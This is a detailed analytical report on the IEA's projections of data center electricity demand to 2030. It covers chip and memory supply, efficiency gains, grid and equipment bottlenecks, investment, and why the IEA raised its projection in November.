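War in the Middle East has added the risk of a helium shortage. Chip factories use helium for cooling and to prevent contamination. The IEA reports that Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before damage to its plants cut production. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Chip makers have so far relied on inventories and other suppliers.

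Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. The agency describes this as broadly in line with the additions in its Base Case, but the published figures suggest that memory supply leaves more room than that. Total installed capacity grows by an average of 22 GW a year in the Base Case, a figure that includes conventional servers and cooling. Additions of accelerated servers alone reach only about 20 GW a year by 2030, and would be about 12 GW in 2027 on the path of even growth described above.

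If the analysts' estimate is right and covers only AI servers, there would be enough memory for more AI servers than the Base Case includes, and for the extra 2 GW a year that the November projection implies. The comparison is uncertain because the IEA does not say whether the 25 GW includes cooling, and because shipments may rise faster in the early years than an even path suggests.

### Why denser racks do not multiply demand

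The power density of AI servers, meaning how much power they draw in a given space, increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. That would be a 44-fold increase since 2020, but electricity demand would not necessarily rise by the same factor because it also depends on how much equipment there is.

The IEA's figures for Nvidia hardware show where the increase came from:

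| Generation | Power per chip | Chips per rack | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | About 400 watts | 32 | About 13 kW |
| Blackwell (current in April 2026) | 1,000 watts | 72 | 130 kW |
| Rubin (announced) | Not given | Not given | 600 kW |

Power per chip rose by a factor of 2.5, and chips per rack by 2.25. Engineers pack chips together so that data has less distance to travel and a rack can work as a single computer. Denser packing raises the power per rack but not the power per chip. A million chips fill 31,250 racks at 32 to a rack and about 13,900 at 72, but they would use about the same amount of electricity either way if each chip's power rating stayed the same.

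Together, those two factors account for a 5.6-fold increase, which is only part of the elevenfold rise in density. The rest reflects other equipment in the rack, and perhaps a difference in what the figures count. The 2020 figure is 13 kW, but thirty-two Ampere chips at 400 watts each use 12.8 kW, which leaves almost nothing for the processors, networking and storage that the IEA says the figure includes. If the 2020 figure is too low, density rose less than elevenfold.

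When supply limits how many AI servers can be built, rack density changes the number of racks but not the servers' total rated power. Suppose memory makers can produce enough memory for 25 GW of AI servers in a year. Those servers would fill about 192,000 racks at 130 kW per rack, or about 42,000 at 600 kW.

Older equipment also stays in use, and most servers contain no AI chips. While density rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, electricity use by the world's computing equipment only doubled, from 176 to 352 TWh. Higher density affects building design more than electricity demand, because a 600 kW rack needs liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment.

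### Checking the method against other evidence

The IEA's method gives plausible results for past years, but few of the available checks are fully independent. The IEA cites George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă, who found that estimates drawing on several data sources converge near its own. Kamiya also helped analyze and draft the IEA's report, and Coroamă helped review it. Their finding is useful evidence that the method is sound, but it does not come from a separate team working with separate data.

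The IEA's model can also be compared with company reports. According to the IEA, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft together used 110 TWh in 2024, while its model gives 166 TWh for all hyperscale data centers. The model's figure should be higher because other companies also run such facilities, but these figures are not enough to tell whether the 56 TWh difference is right. The 110 TWh is itself partly an estimate, because the IEA derived Amazon's electricity use from figures for its water use.

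The IEA's numbers for AI chips agree closely with its numbers for AI-focused data centers. The shipment figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 9 GW of accelerated servers in 2025. Separately, the agency estimated that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by half that year, an increase of about 47 to 52 TWh based on the estimates in the previous section. At the load and PUE in the worked example, that increase requires 9 to 10 GW of equipment.

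The same test works for 2030. The 75 GW of accelerated servers that ship from 2026 to 2030 would use about 370 TWh a year at the 2030 averages for hyperscale facilities. If power per chip doubles over the period, shipments start from a lower level in 2025, so the five-year total is about 60 GW and annual use is about 295 TWh. The IEA's projected increase for AI-focused data centers, 310 to 323 TWh, lies between these two estimates. Accounting for retirements and the part-year operation of new servers would lower both estimates, while a higher average load for AI chips would raise them.

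This agreement shows that the published figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct, because they come from the same model. An outside estimate would need to start from chip makers' sales. To match the IEA's figures for AI-focused data centers in 2025, it would have to come to 28 to 30 GW of computing equipment, equivalent to 15 to 17 million Blackwell chips. The real number of chips would be higher, since many are older models that draw less power. Chip counts can't be compared directly, because the IEA publishes chip shipments only relative to their 2025 level.

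### How well the IEA knows current use

As the IEA acknowledges, all global figures for data centers' past electricity use are modeled estimates. Very few governments require operators to report their use, and the largest companies mostly do not publish figures for their data centers alone. In February 2025, the IEA estimated that data centers accounted for 0.9% to 1.3% of world electricity demand in 2022, a range whose top is 44% above its bottom.

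Estimates differ partly because property companies and consultants often report a data center's capacity when full, whereas the IEA counts only the equipment installed in it. Detailed data on installed equipment come mainly from expensive subscription services, so it is hard for outsiders to check the IEA's inputs.

Utilization is even less certain. The agency applies US figures for servers' lifetimes, power use and utilization to the whole world, although China alone accounts for about a quarter of consumption. If the true average load in 2025 was 54% of rated power instead of 49%, data centers used about 535 TWh that year, not 485. That difference is nearly as large as the November revision, but a five-point error in the load would be hard to detect without data from operators.

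An error in the assumed average load would affect the level of the projection more than its growth rate. If the IEA has set average load 10% too low in every year, its figures for 2025 and 2030 are both 10% too low, and consumption still roughly doubles between them. An error in future shipments would also change the growth rate. Better information about current utilization could therefore lead the IEA to raise its 2030 figure without expecting more chips. It is unknown whether this happened in November.

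Another source of error is that companies may store AI servers for months after shipment while they wait for a building or a grid connection. The IEA's method annex describes how shipments are converted into installed equipment, but mentions no allowance for this delay. If a fifth of the roughly 9 GW of accelerated servers shipped in 2025 had stood unused for a full year, the model would have overstated consumption by about 9 TWh, or 2%. The overstatement would grow if shipments continued to outpace the supply of powered buildings, and shrink as operators switched on the stored servers.

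## Efficiency gains and the growth of AI use

AI is becoming much more efficient, but the IEA expects data centers to use more electricity. In slides from June 2026, it said the efficiency of AI models and hardware was improving faster than that of any energy technology in history.

### Three measures of efficiency

Energy per task is the electricity needed to do one thing for a user, such as answering a question. Energy per unit of computation is the electricity a chip needs for a fixed amount of arithmetic. Facility efficiency is what PUE measures. The three are related:

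Energy per task = computation per task × energy per unit of computation × PUE

The table applies this to an invented AI service. Energy is in watt-hours (Wh), and a thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour.

| Change | Units of computation per task | Energy per unit | PUE | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.002 Wh | 1.2 | 0.24 Wh |
| Better software | 50 | 0.002 Wh | 1.2 | 0.12 Wh |
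| Better chips | 100 | 0.001 Wh | 1.2 | 0.12 Wh |
| Better cooling | 100 | 0.002 Wh | 1.1 | 0.22 Wh |
| Better chips, but much longer answers | 1,000 | 0.001 Wh | 1.2 | 1.2 Wh |

In the last row the chips are twice as efficient as at the start, and each task uses five times as much electricity.

PUE can even get worse when a data center saves electricity. If the computers use 100 kilowatt-hours and the supporting equipment uses 20, PUE is 1.2. Better software might cut the computers' use to 50 while the supporting equipment's use falls only to 15, because some of that equipment, such as cooling, runs regardless. PUE then rises to 1.3, although total consumption has dropped from 120 kilowatt-hours to 65.

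### What a query uses

In April 2026, the IEA reported that the energy used per AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, and that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. If simple AI queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centers consume.

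The search figure comes from a short calculation:

10 billion queries a day × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.65 TWh

Ten billion is roughly the number of internet searches made worldwide each day, and four times the 2.5 billion prompts ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025. The IEA chose 1 Wh as a generous average that allows for some heavier queries. The published figures it cites, all from 2025, are lower. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.24 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. Researchers at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.34 Wh for leading models with more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 0.34 Wh each, ten billion queries a day would use only 1.2 TWh a year.

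These figures support the claim that generating simple text uses little energy, but they provide little information about other uses of AI. Generating a high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text reply, and generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more energy. So do agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, often using other software.

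For text and agents, the IEA based its comparison on a benchmark from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The estimates run from 0.05 Wh for the lightest text generation to 50 Wh, 1,000 times as much, for an agent that uses reasoning. The agent calls a model only four to six times. At five calls, each would use about 10 Wh, or 200 times as much as the lightest text reply, so most of the difference comes from how much the model processes and writes in each call.

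The range is better evidence of the scale of consumption than of how much any particular product uses. It covers only the graphics processors' consumption, and the benchmark runs models under standard conditions, without the optimizations a commercial service would use. The IEA also derived the agent figures from the amount of text processed instead of measuring working agents.

### Software gains and hardware gains

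Software has produced some of the largest efficiency gains, often on chips that companies already own. The IEA cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Smaller specialized models can also match older general-purpose ones on narrow tasks.

Other savings come from how companies run a finished model. They can process many users' requests in one batch, store results for reuse, or calculate with less precise numbers. Better scheduling reduces the time that chips spend waiting for work. This lowers energy per task by raising utilization, so a data center may do much more work while its total energy consumption rises.

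Hardware improves more slowly. Over the past decade, the leading AI chips have delivered 30% to 40% more computation per watt each year, and the IEA says these gains are gradually slowing. Data centers also get these gains only as operators install new machines. Facility improvements are slower still, because the cooling design and local climate largely fix a building's PUE once it is built. Lowering a building's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its total electricity use by a quarter, but this is a one-time saving.

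Multiplying the two published rates gives a rough test of the tenfold claim:

2.8 (software) × 1.35 (chips) ≈ 3.8 a year

This falls well short of ten. The estimate by Ho and colleagues concerns training more than everyday use, so it probably misses much of what companies gain from running models more efficiently. Google's experience suggests those gains can be large. The company reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt in the 12 months to May 2025, which implies the median prompt had used about 8 Wh a year earlier. Chips improving at the usual rate would explain a factor of 1.35, leaving a factor of 24 for everything else.

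A tenfold yearly fall is therefore plausible for simple text at a company that has worked hard on efficiency. It is much less clear whether the fall can continue for several years, because a company that has already started batching requests and using a smaller model cannot make the same savings again.

New designs could speed up gains in hardware efficiency. Moving data between chips and memory takes a growing share of AI systems' energy. To reduce it, manufacturers are developing ways to stack memory directly on processors and replace electrical connections with optical ones. The IEA expects optical links between chips from around 2027 or 2028, but considers their effect across whole fleets of data centers uncertain.

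### Why efficiency may not stop growth

The case for continued growth has four premises: the cost of a task falls, use rises, tasks require more computation, and the available chips stay busy. If all four hold, better efficiency lets data centers do more work but doesn't reduce their electricity use.

The fall in cost is the best-supported claim. Along with the figures for energy per query, the IEA cites industry reports that the cost per token has dropped by orders of magnitude over several years. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Tasks do not necessarily become cheaper as token prices fall, because an agent may use thousands of times as many tokens as a chatbot reply.

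There is also good evidence that AI use is rising. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two thirds, which could reflect heavier use, higher prices or more business customers. The agency notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often or how intensively people use AI.

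The IEA connects rising use to falling cost through the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. When a service becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total energy use rises. This requires use to grow by a larger factor than energy per task falls. The growth in users alone is far too small. Three times as many users, each sending the same number of simple queries at a tenth of the energy, would use 70% less electricity.

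It is also hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower costs, because AI systems became more capable over the same period and many people may have started using them for that reason. A company that adopts a coding agent because it has become reliable would probably have adopted it at last year's energy cost too.

The argument therefore depends heavily on each task using more energy. Reasoning models and agents are now available on the major platforms, and the IEA observes that competition leads companies to use larger models than many tasks need. Agents can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer, which removes a natural limit on demand. At 0.34 Wh per query, the 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025 would power 3.9 trillion text queries a day, or nearly 500 for every person on Earth. People could not read that much text, but software can generate and process it without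 anyone reading it.

Nobody has published the share of computing that goes to agents, video and other heavy work, which would settle the matter. The companies that disclosed energy per query did not say how they divide their capacity among uses. In its June slides, the IEA instead inferred "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents" from the level of investment and its own projection of electricity use. This is a reasonable account of what investors must expect, but it is not evidence that they are right, because it assumes that the equipment they are paying for will be used.

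The premise that chips stay busy has the least direct evidence. The agency calculated the 50% growth in AI-focused data centers' consumption in 2025 using an assumed load, so that figure can't show whether chips were idle.

The published query figures also account for only a small share of AI's electricity use. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, at 0.34 Wh each, use 0.31 TWh a year, about 0.2% of the 142 to 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025 according to the estimates above. Even the hypothetical 3.65 TWh for all internet searches would be only about 2.5%. Much of the rest presumably goes to training, video, recommendation systems, business software and agents. The IEA says that running models now takes more energy than training them, although it gives no percentages. Underused equipment could also account for part of the difference.

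### A worked example

A service starts with 100 simple tasks that use one unit of energy each, for a total of 100. Energy per task then falls tenfold and the number of tasks rises fourfold. If all the tasks were still simple, the total would fall to 40:

400 tasks × 0.1 = 40

Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are agent jobs that need 500 times as much energy as a simple task at the new, lower rate:

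Simple tasks: 360 × 0.1 = 36

Agent jobs: 40 × 500 × 0.1 = 2,000

Total: 2,036

Energy use has risen about twentyfold despite the tenfold gain in efficiency, and the agent jobs account for 98% of it. The result is very sensitive to how common and how heavy these jobs are:

| Share of tasks that are heavy | Energy of a heavy task, compared with a simple one | Total energy, compared with the start |
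|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4 times |
| 0.3% | 500 times | 1.0 times |
| 1% | 500 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 4.4 times |
| 10% | 500 times | 20.4 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 40.4 times |

With heavy tasks at 500 times the energy, three in every thousand would be enough to cancel the whole saving.

The example also shows why a median can mislead. In the second period, the median task uses 0.1 units, a tenth of what it used before, while the average task uses 5.1, five times the earlier average. Google's median for Gemini could keep falling even if a minority of heavy prompts sharply raised the company's total consumption.

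The twentyfold rise comes from agent jobs growing from none to 10% of a service's tasks, a shift that can happen only once. If energy per task fell tenfold again the next year and the number of tasks rose fourfold again, but the share of agent jobs stayed at 10%, consumption would drop by 60%, from 2,036 units to 814. For consumption to keep growing, the share of heavy tasks would have to keep rising, the tasks themselves get heavier, or the number of tasks grow more than tenfold a year.

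Actual consumption could not rise twentyfold in a year either, because manufacturers could not supply enough chips. Companies would have to raise prices, restrict use or switch customers to smaller models.

### Could efficiency outrun use?

If efficiency keeps improving at recent rates, AI companies will need an enormous amount of new work to keep their equipment busy. Suppose that AI-focused data centers triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, as in the April projection. The work they do, measured in tasks like those of 2025, would then have to grow as follows:

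| Yearly improvement in energy per task | Growth in work, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (chips alone) | About 13-fold |
| 3.8-fold (chips and the eight-month halving) | About 2,400-fold |
| 10-fold | 300,000-fold |

Heavier tasks would absorb part of this. If the average task in 2030 needed a thousand times as much computation as in 2025, the middle row would require only 2.4 times as many tasks, which is easy to imagine, but the bottom row would still require 300 times as many. Unless the tenfold improvement slows well before 2030 or AI takes on far more work than present use suggests, companies will have more chips than they can use and will buy fewer.

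Efficiency gains offset most of the growth in computing in the early 2010s. Some investors doubt that demand for AI will justify the spending. The IEA reports that the market value of the largest cloud companies and chip designers stagnated between October 2025 and February 2026, while newer companies that rent out AI computing lost almost all the gains they had made since March 2025. Weak demand would lower electricity use mainly by reducing server purchases, since installed servers draw power even when idle.

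The best reply is that the supply of chips, rather than the demand for computing, currently limits AI use. Suppose an AI company has 100 chips but enough work for 150. If new software cuts the computation per task by 30%, the work still needs 105 chips, so all 100 stay busy. The company serves more customers, and its electricity use hardly changes. If the software cuts computation by 50%, the work needs only 75 chips, and the other 25 stand idle unless new work arrives.

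This reply is strong for the next year or so, while memory for AI chips remains scarce. The IEA also reports that chip manufacturers' share prices kept rising even as those of their customers' customers stalled, which suggests that buyers still wanted more chips than the factories could make. But a backlog keeps electricity demand from falling only while it is larger than the savings from efficiency, and nobody has published its size. Energy per task can fall tenfold in a year, so a backlog of 50% could disappear within months if use stopped growing.

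The reply is much weaker for 2030. About half of the Base Case's new AI servers ship in 2029 and 2030, when new memory factories should be running. By then, chips will stay busy only if there is enough profitable work for them.

### What the IEA changed

The IEA says that its April 2026 projections "incorporate substantial improvements in energy efficiency over time", but its chapter on efficiency gives no yearly rate of improvement. PUE is the only assumption that can be compared directly, and its 2030 value did not change. The model's formula does not include energy per task, so any change in the agency's view of software or chips could have affected the 2030 total only through server shipments, power ratings or load.

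It reports only one change, to the High Efficiency Case, in which AI and digital services meet the same demand with less electricity. In April 2025, the IEA assumed stronger progress in software, hardware and infrastructure in that case than in the Base Case. A year later, it described the case as "largely unchanged", except that its path separates from the Base Case somewhat later. It attributed the later separation to strong near-term investment and the spread of energy-intensive uses such as agents. So the agency had become more doubtful that extra efficiency would reduce consumption soon, even though it had just reported record improvements in energy per task.

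It is unknown whether the November Outlook changed any efficiency assumption. Kitson attributes the growth mainly to AI's energy needs and does not mention efficiency. If AI-focused data centers account for the additional 55 TWh, their consumption in 2030 is about 12% higher than in the April projection. To produce that increase, computing work would only have to grow 2.3% a year faster, relative to efficiency, than the agency previously assumed. Estimates of annual efficiency gains range from about fourfold to more than thirtyfold, so the available data could not confirm or rule out such a small difference.

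## How fast data centers can be built and powered

Data centers use electricity only once they are built and connected to a power supply. In April 2026 the IEA kept its 2030 projection almost unchanged because companies were spending far more on data centers but finding it harder to get equipment and grid connections. It raised the projection in November, possibly because construction had sped up, but company plans are a poor guide to how many data centers will be running by 2030.

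### From announcement to operation

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has published a plan or applied for a grid connection | It may drop the plan, or build later or elsewhere |
| Contracted | It has signed for land, power, equipment or customers | Contracts may be conditional, and deliveries may slip |
| Under construction | Builders are working on the site | The building may have to wait for transformers, chips or a connection |
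| Operating | Servers are running | The building may be only partly full |

Adding these stages together counts the same project several times. Suppose a company announces a campus of 1,000 megawatts (MW), signs a grid contract for 600 MW, starts building 300 MW and has 100 MW running. Those figures add up to 2,000 MW, twice the announced capacity. The campus would draw only about 48 MW if the 100 MW in operation ran at the worldwide average load of about 48%.

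Lists of projects overstate future demand for other reasons too. A developer may apply for connections at several sites and build at only one. The IEA notes that owners often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill their buildings with servers gradually. Some projects will not open until after 2030.

In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT's queue of large electricity users seeking connections grew from 63 GW in December 2024, when data centers made up about three quarters of it, to over 230 GW in January 2026. The most power Texas has ever used at one time is 85 GW. The queue is slightly larger than the installed capacity of all the world's data centers in 2030 in the Base Case, 226 GW.

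British plans also far exceed the projection. Britain's 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* from the IET, a professional body for engineers. The Base Case projects only 27 GW for all of Europe in 2030.

The IEA used a more selective list, a market research firm's worldwide list of hyperscale and colocation projects, and found that building all of them would at least double the industry's installed capacity. In the Base Case, capacity roughly doubles by 2030. That projection would still hold if companies abandoned most of the Texas queue, but not if they abandoned most of the projects on the worldwide list and no others took their place.

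Data center operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in early 2026, according to the IEA. The first of these reactors should start operating only around 2030, so data centers may get no power from these agreements by then.

### Why the April projection barely moved

The evidence for a higher projection was strong. Five technology companies made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, largely in data centers, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. The expected 2026 total of $715 billion exceeds annual investment in the entire US energy sector. At least 37 US states had tax incentives for data centers by late 2025. Satellite images showed that the capacity of advanced data centers designed for AI, which the IEA calls "AI factories", had more than tripled in 18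 months.

The IEA decided that the Base Case still struck the right balance and that very fast growth before 2030 had become less likely. It acknowledged that booming investment seemed to call for an upward revision, but transformers, gas turbines and grid connections were scarce, memory chips had become scarce too, and local opposition was growing. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a slide deck presented for the IEA in June, gave the same explanation.

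However, the scarcest input limits how much companies can build, so stronger demand does not automatically offset a tighter bottleneck. If companies want 120 data centers but can get transformers for only 100, they build 100. If demand then rises to 150 while the supply of transformers falls to enough for 95, they build 95. Extra demand makes up for a tighter bottleneck only if the extra spending helps relieve it, for example by paying for new factories.

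An unchanged total therefore makes most sense if supply already limited construction to roughly the Base Case level. The IEA's comparison of its Base Case with the number of servers that memory makers can support fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the 2030 figure should rise when bottlenecks ease or turn out to be less severe than the agency thought, and not simply because companies plan to spend more. This is an inference, since the IEA does not publish separate estimates of the two effects.

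### What the spending buys

Spending is growing much faster than the IEA's projected equipment shipments. In the Base Case, AI chip shipments grow by an average of 17% a year, compared with a 75% rise in spending in 2026. Shipments may grow faster than average that year. Companies are also paying for land and buildings they will use later, and higher prices, especially for memory, mean that each dollar buys less.

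By October 2026, company spending plans had risen a little further. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). These plans total up to $740 billion, compared with the IEA's April figure of $715 billion, which appears to cover the same four companies and Oracle.

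An advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computers, according to the IEA. The $25 billion difference would pay for only 0.5 to 0.6 GW, and three times as much would pay for less than 2 GW. Changes in company plans for 2026 are therefore too small to account for the November revision, though plans for later years could matter more.

### Dependence on outside finance

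Companies also have to keep raising money until 2030. The IEA estimated in April that its projection required $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, too much for AI companies to pay from their own funds. The largest companies' investment plans for 2026 would use almost all the cash their businesses generate that year. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025.

Investors had become more cautious by early 2026. A loss of confidence would affect 2030 more than 2027, because companies can still decide not to order servers for the later years. Governments may also restrain construction. Senior officials in China have warned against overinvestment in data centers, and developers there have canceled many projects.

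### Waiting for equipment and grid connections

A data center needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity from the grid to one that the site can use. It also needs a connection with enough capacity, and sometimes the grid operator has to build new lines or power plants first. The IEA gives these waiting times:

| Item | Wait | Arrival if ordered at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center building | One to two years | 2027 to 2028 |
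| Transformers | Two to three years on average | 2028 to 2029 |
| Gas turbines | Around five years | 2031 |
| Grid connection | As long as five to ten years in many places | 2031 to 2036 |

New transmission lines are on the agency's list of bottlenecks too, but it gives no waiting time for them in the text.

In places with the longest queues, a developer that applies for a grid connection now will not get one before 2031. Most data centers using grid power there in 2030 will already be connected today or have been waiting for years. The large growth of queues in 2025 therefore has little bearing on the 2030 figure.

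The longest waits apply only in some places, and developers can choose sites where power is available sooner. Large companies also ordered some of their equipment before the waits grew. This helps explain how data center consumption grew by 70 TWh in 2025 despite the shortages.

Grid operators are trying to shorten the queues. Some discourage speculative applications by asking developers for larger upfront payments, or connect the projects that are ready first. Others offer faster connections to customers that accept interruptions when the grid is short of capacity. According to the IEA, projects totaling more than 2,500 GW are stuck in queues worldwide, and up to 1,600 GW of them could connect in the near term with such reforms and technology that lets existing lines carry more power. Those totals include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so they don't measure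 demand.

### Generating power on site

Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating electricity at the data center, usually from natural gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. In its April report, the agency counted much more planned capacity, over 100 GW, with about 13 GW of it outside the United States. Two months later, Kauf gave a US total of 47 GW. The two counts probably differ so much because they use different rules for which projects to include.

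Satellite images give a better idea of progress. The IEA tracked 63 planned or existing plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Preparing the site | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | 5% |

By February 2026, developers had started work on about 13 GW, or 26%, of this capacity. To reach even 15 GW by 2030, they would have to finish all 13 GW and add plants that they had not yet started or that the agency did not track.

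Onsite power is hard to make reliable enough for a data center. Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Gas turbines are available for only 85% to 95% of the year because they break down and need maintenance. A 1 GW data center that relies on them therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. If all the turbines share a gas pipeline and it fails, the spares stop too, so the site may also need a second fuel.

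AI data centers also change their power demand very quickly. In one documented case, demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine adapted from an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting. Operators use batteries to absorb such jumps in demand.

Onsite gas power is expensive, but AI companies may still use it. The IEA puts its cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour when turbines are available 85% of the time, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers on the grid in states such as Texas and Louisiana. At the 70% load the agency assumes, onsite gas adds about $740 to $980 a year for each kilowatt of data center capacity. That is roughly 2% of the cost of building an advanced AI data center, and a company might well pay it to avoid leaving its servers idle for a year.

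Turbine supply is a harder limit. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, slightly over 40% of the world total, which implies worldwide orders of about 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. About a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centers, which compete for turbines with utilities and buyers abroad. For developers that have not yet ordered, onsite gas may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection.

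How much onsite gas gets built could still affect the 2030 figure. If 15 GW includes the largest reserve of spare turbines and 27 GW the smallest, they can support between 9 and 21 GW of data centers:

15 GW ÷ 1.7 × 70% × 8,760 hours ≈ 54 TWh

27 GW ÷ 1.3 × 70% × 8,760 hours ≈ 127 TWh

The 73 TWh gap is larger than the November revision, but it overstates the effect on total consumption because some of these data centers would get grid power if they had no turbines. The largest onsite project so far, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and used them less once it had a 150 MW grid connection and batteries.

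### Local opposition

Residents object to data centers because of their effects on the environment and electricity prices. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth $98 billion faced cancellation or delay, according to Data Center Watch, a research group cited by the IEA. At a cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, those projects would total 2.0 to 2.5 GW. A full year at that rate would affect 8 to 10 GW, compared with the 22 GW that the Base Case adds worldwide each year.

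The loss by 2030 would be smaller, because developers can resolve some disputes in time or build elsewhere. But they have generally not moved far from cities. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Opposition could also lead states to withdraw their tax incentives, which would affect even projects without local opponents.

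### What the November Outlook adds

The new Outlook gives more examples of plans that far exceed what the grid can support. Asianet Newsable names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, and reports that developers will not complete all the projects. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reports in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) that the data centers planned in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than all customers there now use at peak.

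Large AI projects worldwide account for 50 GW of planned demand, about the same as Britain's peak demand. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 of these projects, which makes the average about 540 MW. The 140 British proposals also total 50 GW, but this is a coincidence.

If all 93 projects were running by 2030 at the worldwide average load, they would use about 210 TWh a year. The April projection already included more growth than that from AI-focused data centers, 310 to 323 TWh. The 50 GW therefore supports a higher total only if the IEA had previously expected many of these projects to open later or not at all.

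Morales describes power grids, rather than AI chips, as the bottleneck. The IEA's list of bottlenecks is broader and still includes chip packaging and memory. The main constraint can vary by location, since a company in Northern Virginia may have servers it cannot power, while one elsewhere has enough power but is waiting for servers.

The Outlook reports data center investment of $565 billion in 2025 and projects about $4 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to 东方财富网. In April the IEA's figure for the same five years was $3.9 trillion. The new total averages $800 billion a year, 42% above the 2025 level, but investors may already be spending more than that. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* cites a Bank of America estimate, dated 23 October, of $1 trillion in 2026 alone.

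If the bank's $2.1 trillion is also spending in a single year and the rise is steady, investors will spend about $4.6 trillion in three years, more than the IEA projects for five years. The bank may count things the IEA leaves out. If it doesn't, the IEA's total implies that spending will fall after 2026, to an average of $750 billion a year. Spending could fall if finance runs short or memory prices drop, but the comparison suggests that the IEA's projection does not depend on unusually optimistic assumptions about spending.

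东方财富网 also reports that AI data centers will receive about three quarters of the new investment. Asianet Newsable reports that they will account for about three quarters of the growth in electricity use. Both may be correct, but if the fraction applies only to investment, the earlier inference that AI facilities account for the whole upward revision loses its main support.

### Whether faster construction explains the increase

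Press coverage of the Outlook does not explain why the IEA raised its projection from 950 to about 1,000 TWh. Faster construction is a plausible reason, given how quickly companies have been building AI data centers and how much they are spending. A data center that takes one or two years to build can easily open before 2030 if its owner has secured power and equipment.

The investment figures do not clearly support this explanation. Using 55 TWh more would take about 11 GW of extra computing equipment, as calculated above. At the IEA's cost for advanced AI data centers, that would require $440 to $550 billion of additional investment:

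11 million kW × $40,000 = $440 billion

11 million kW × $50,000 = $550 billion

The reported total rose by only about $100 billion, from $3.9 trillion to "about $4 trillion." Adding the full $440 to $550 billion would bring it to between $4.34 and $4.45 trillion, which is still "about $4 trillion" when rounded to the nearest trillion. If the figure was rounded more finely, extra construction at this cost could account for only part of the rise in the projection. A fall in the cost per kilowatt would weaken this test, but the shortages make that unlikely.

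Shortages of power and equipment might also have limited data centers less than the IEA assumed in April. More onsite generation or faster grid connections would let companies use servers they would otherwise have stored. But nothing in the coverage indicates that the IEA now expects grid delays or equipment shortages to end sooner.

The difference could also arise without extra buildings. If the average load in 2030 were 51% of rated power instead of 48%, the equipment already in the Base Case would use about 1,000 TWh. A higher estimate of current use would have a similar effect, and rounding or the change of scenario could explain part of the difference.

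The IEA's April report also included a figure of over 1,000 TWh for 2030, for the electricity that power plants generate to supply data centers. Its breakdown by fuel implies about 1,025 TWh, roughly 8% more than data centers' projected consumption, which losses between power plants and customers would explain. If the November figure were also for generation, there might have been no upward revision. However, Kitson calls it total electricity consumption and Euronews describes it as power that data centers could use, so a mix-up of the two measures is unlikely.

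## How sensitive the 2030 figure is to its assumptions

Fairly small changes in the IEA's assumptions would move its 2030 projection by more than the November revision did. If electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 30% a year instead of about 25%, the 2030 total would be about 110 TWh higher, twice the revision. The IEA explored this uncertainty with three sensitivity cases in April 2025 and reran them in April 2026. In the rerun, the high case for 2030 was 1,008 TWh, almost exactly the figure the IEA published in November for one of its main scenarios.

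### The three sensitivity cases

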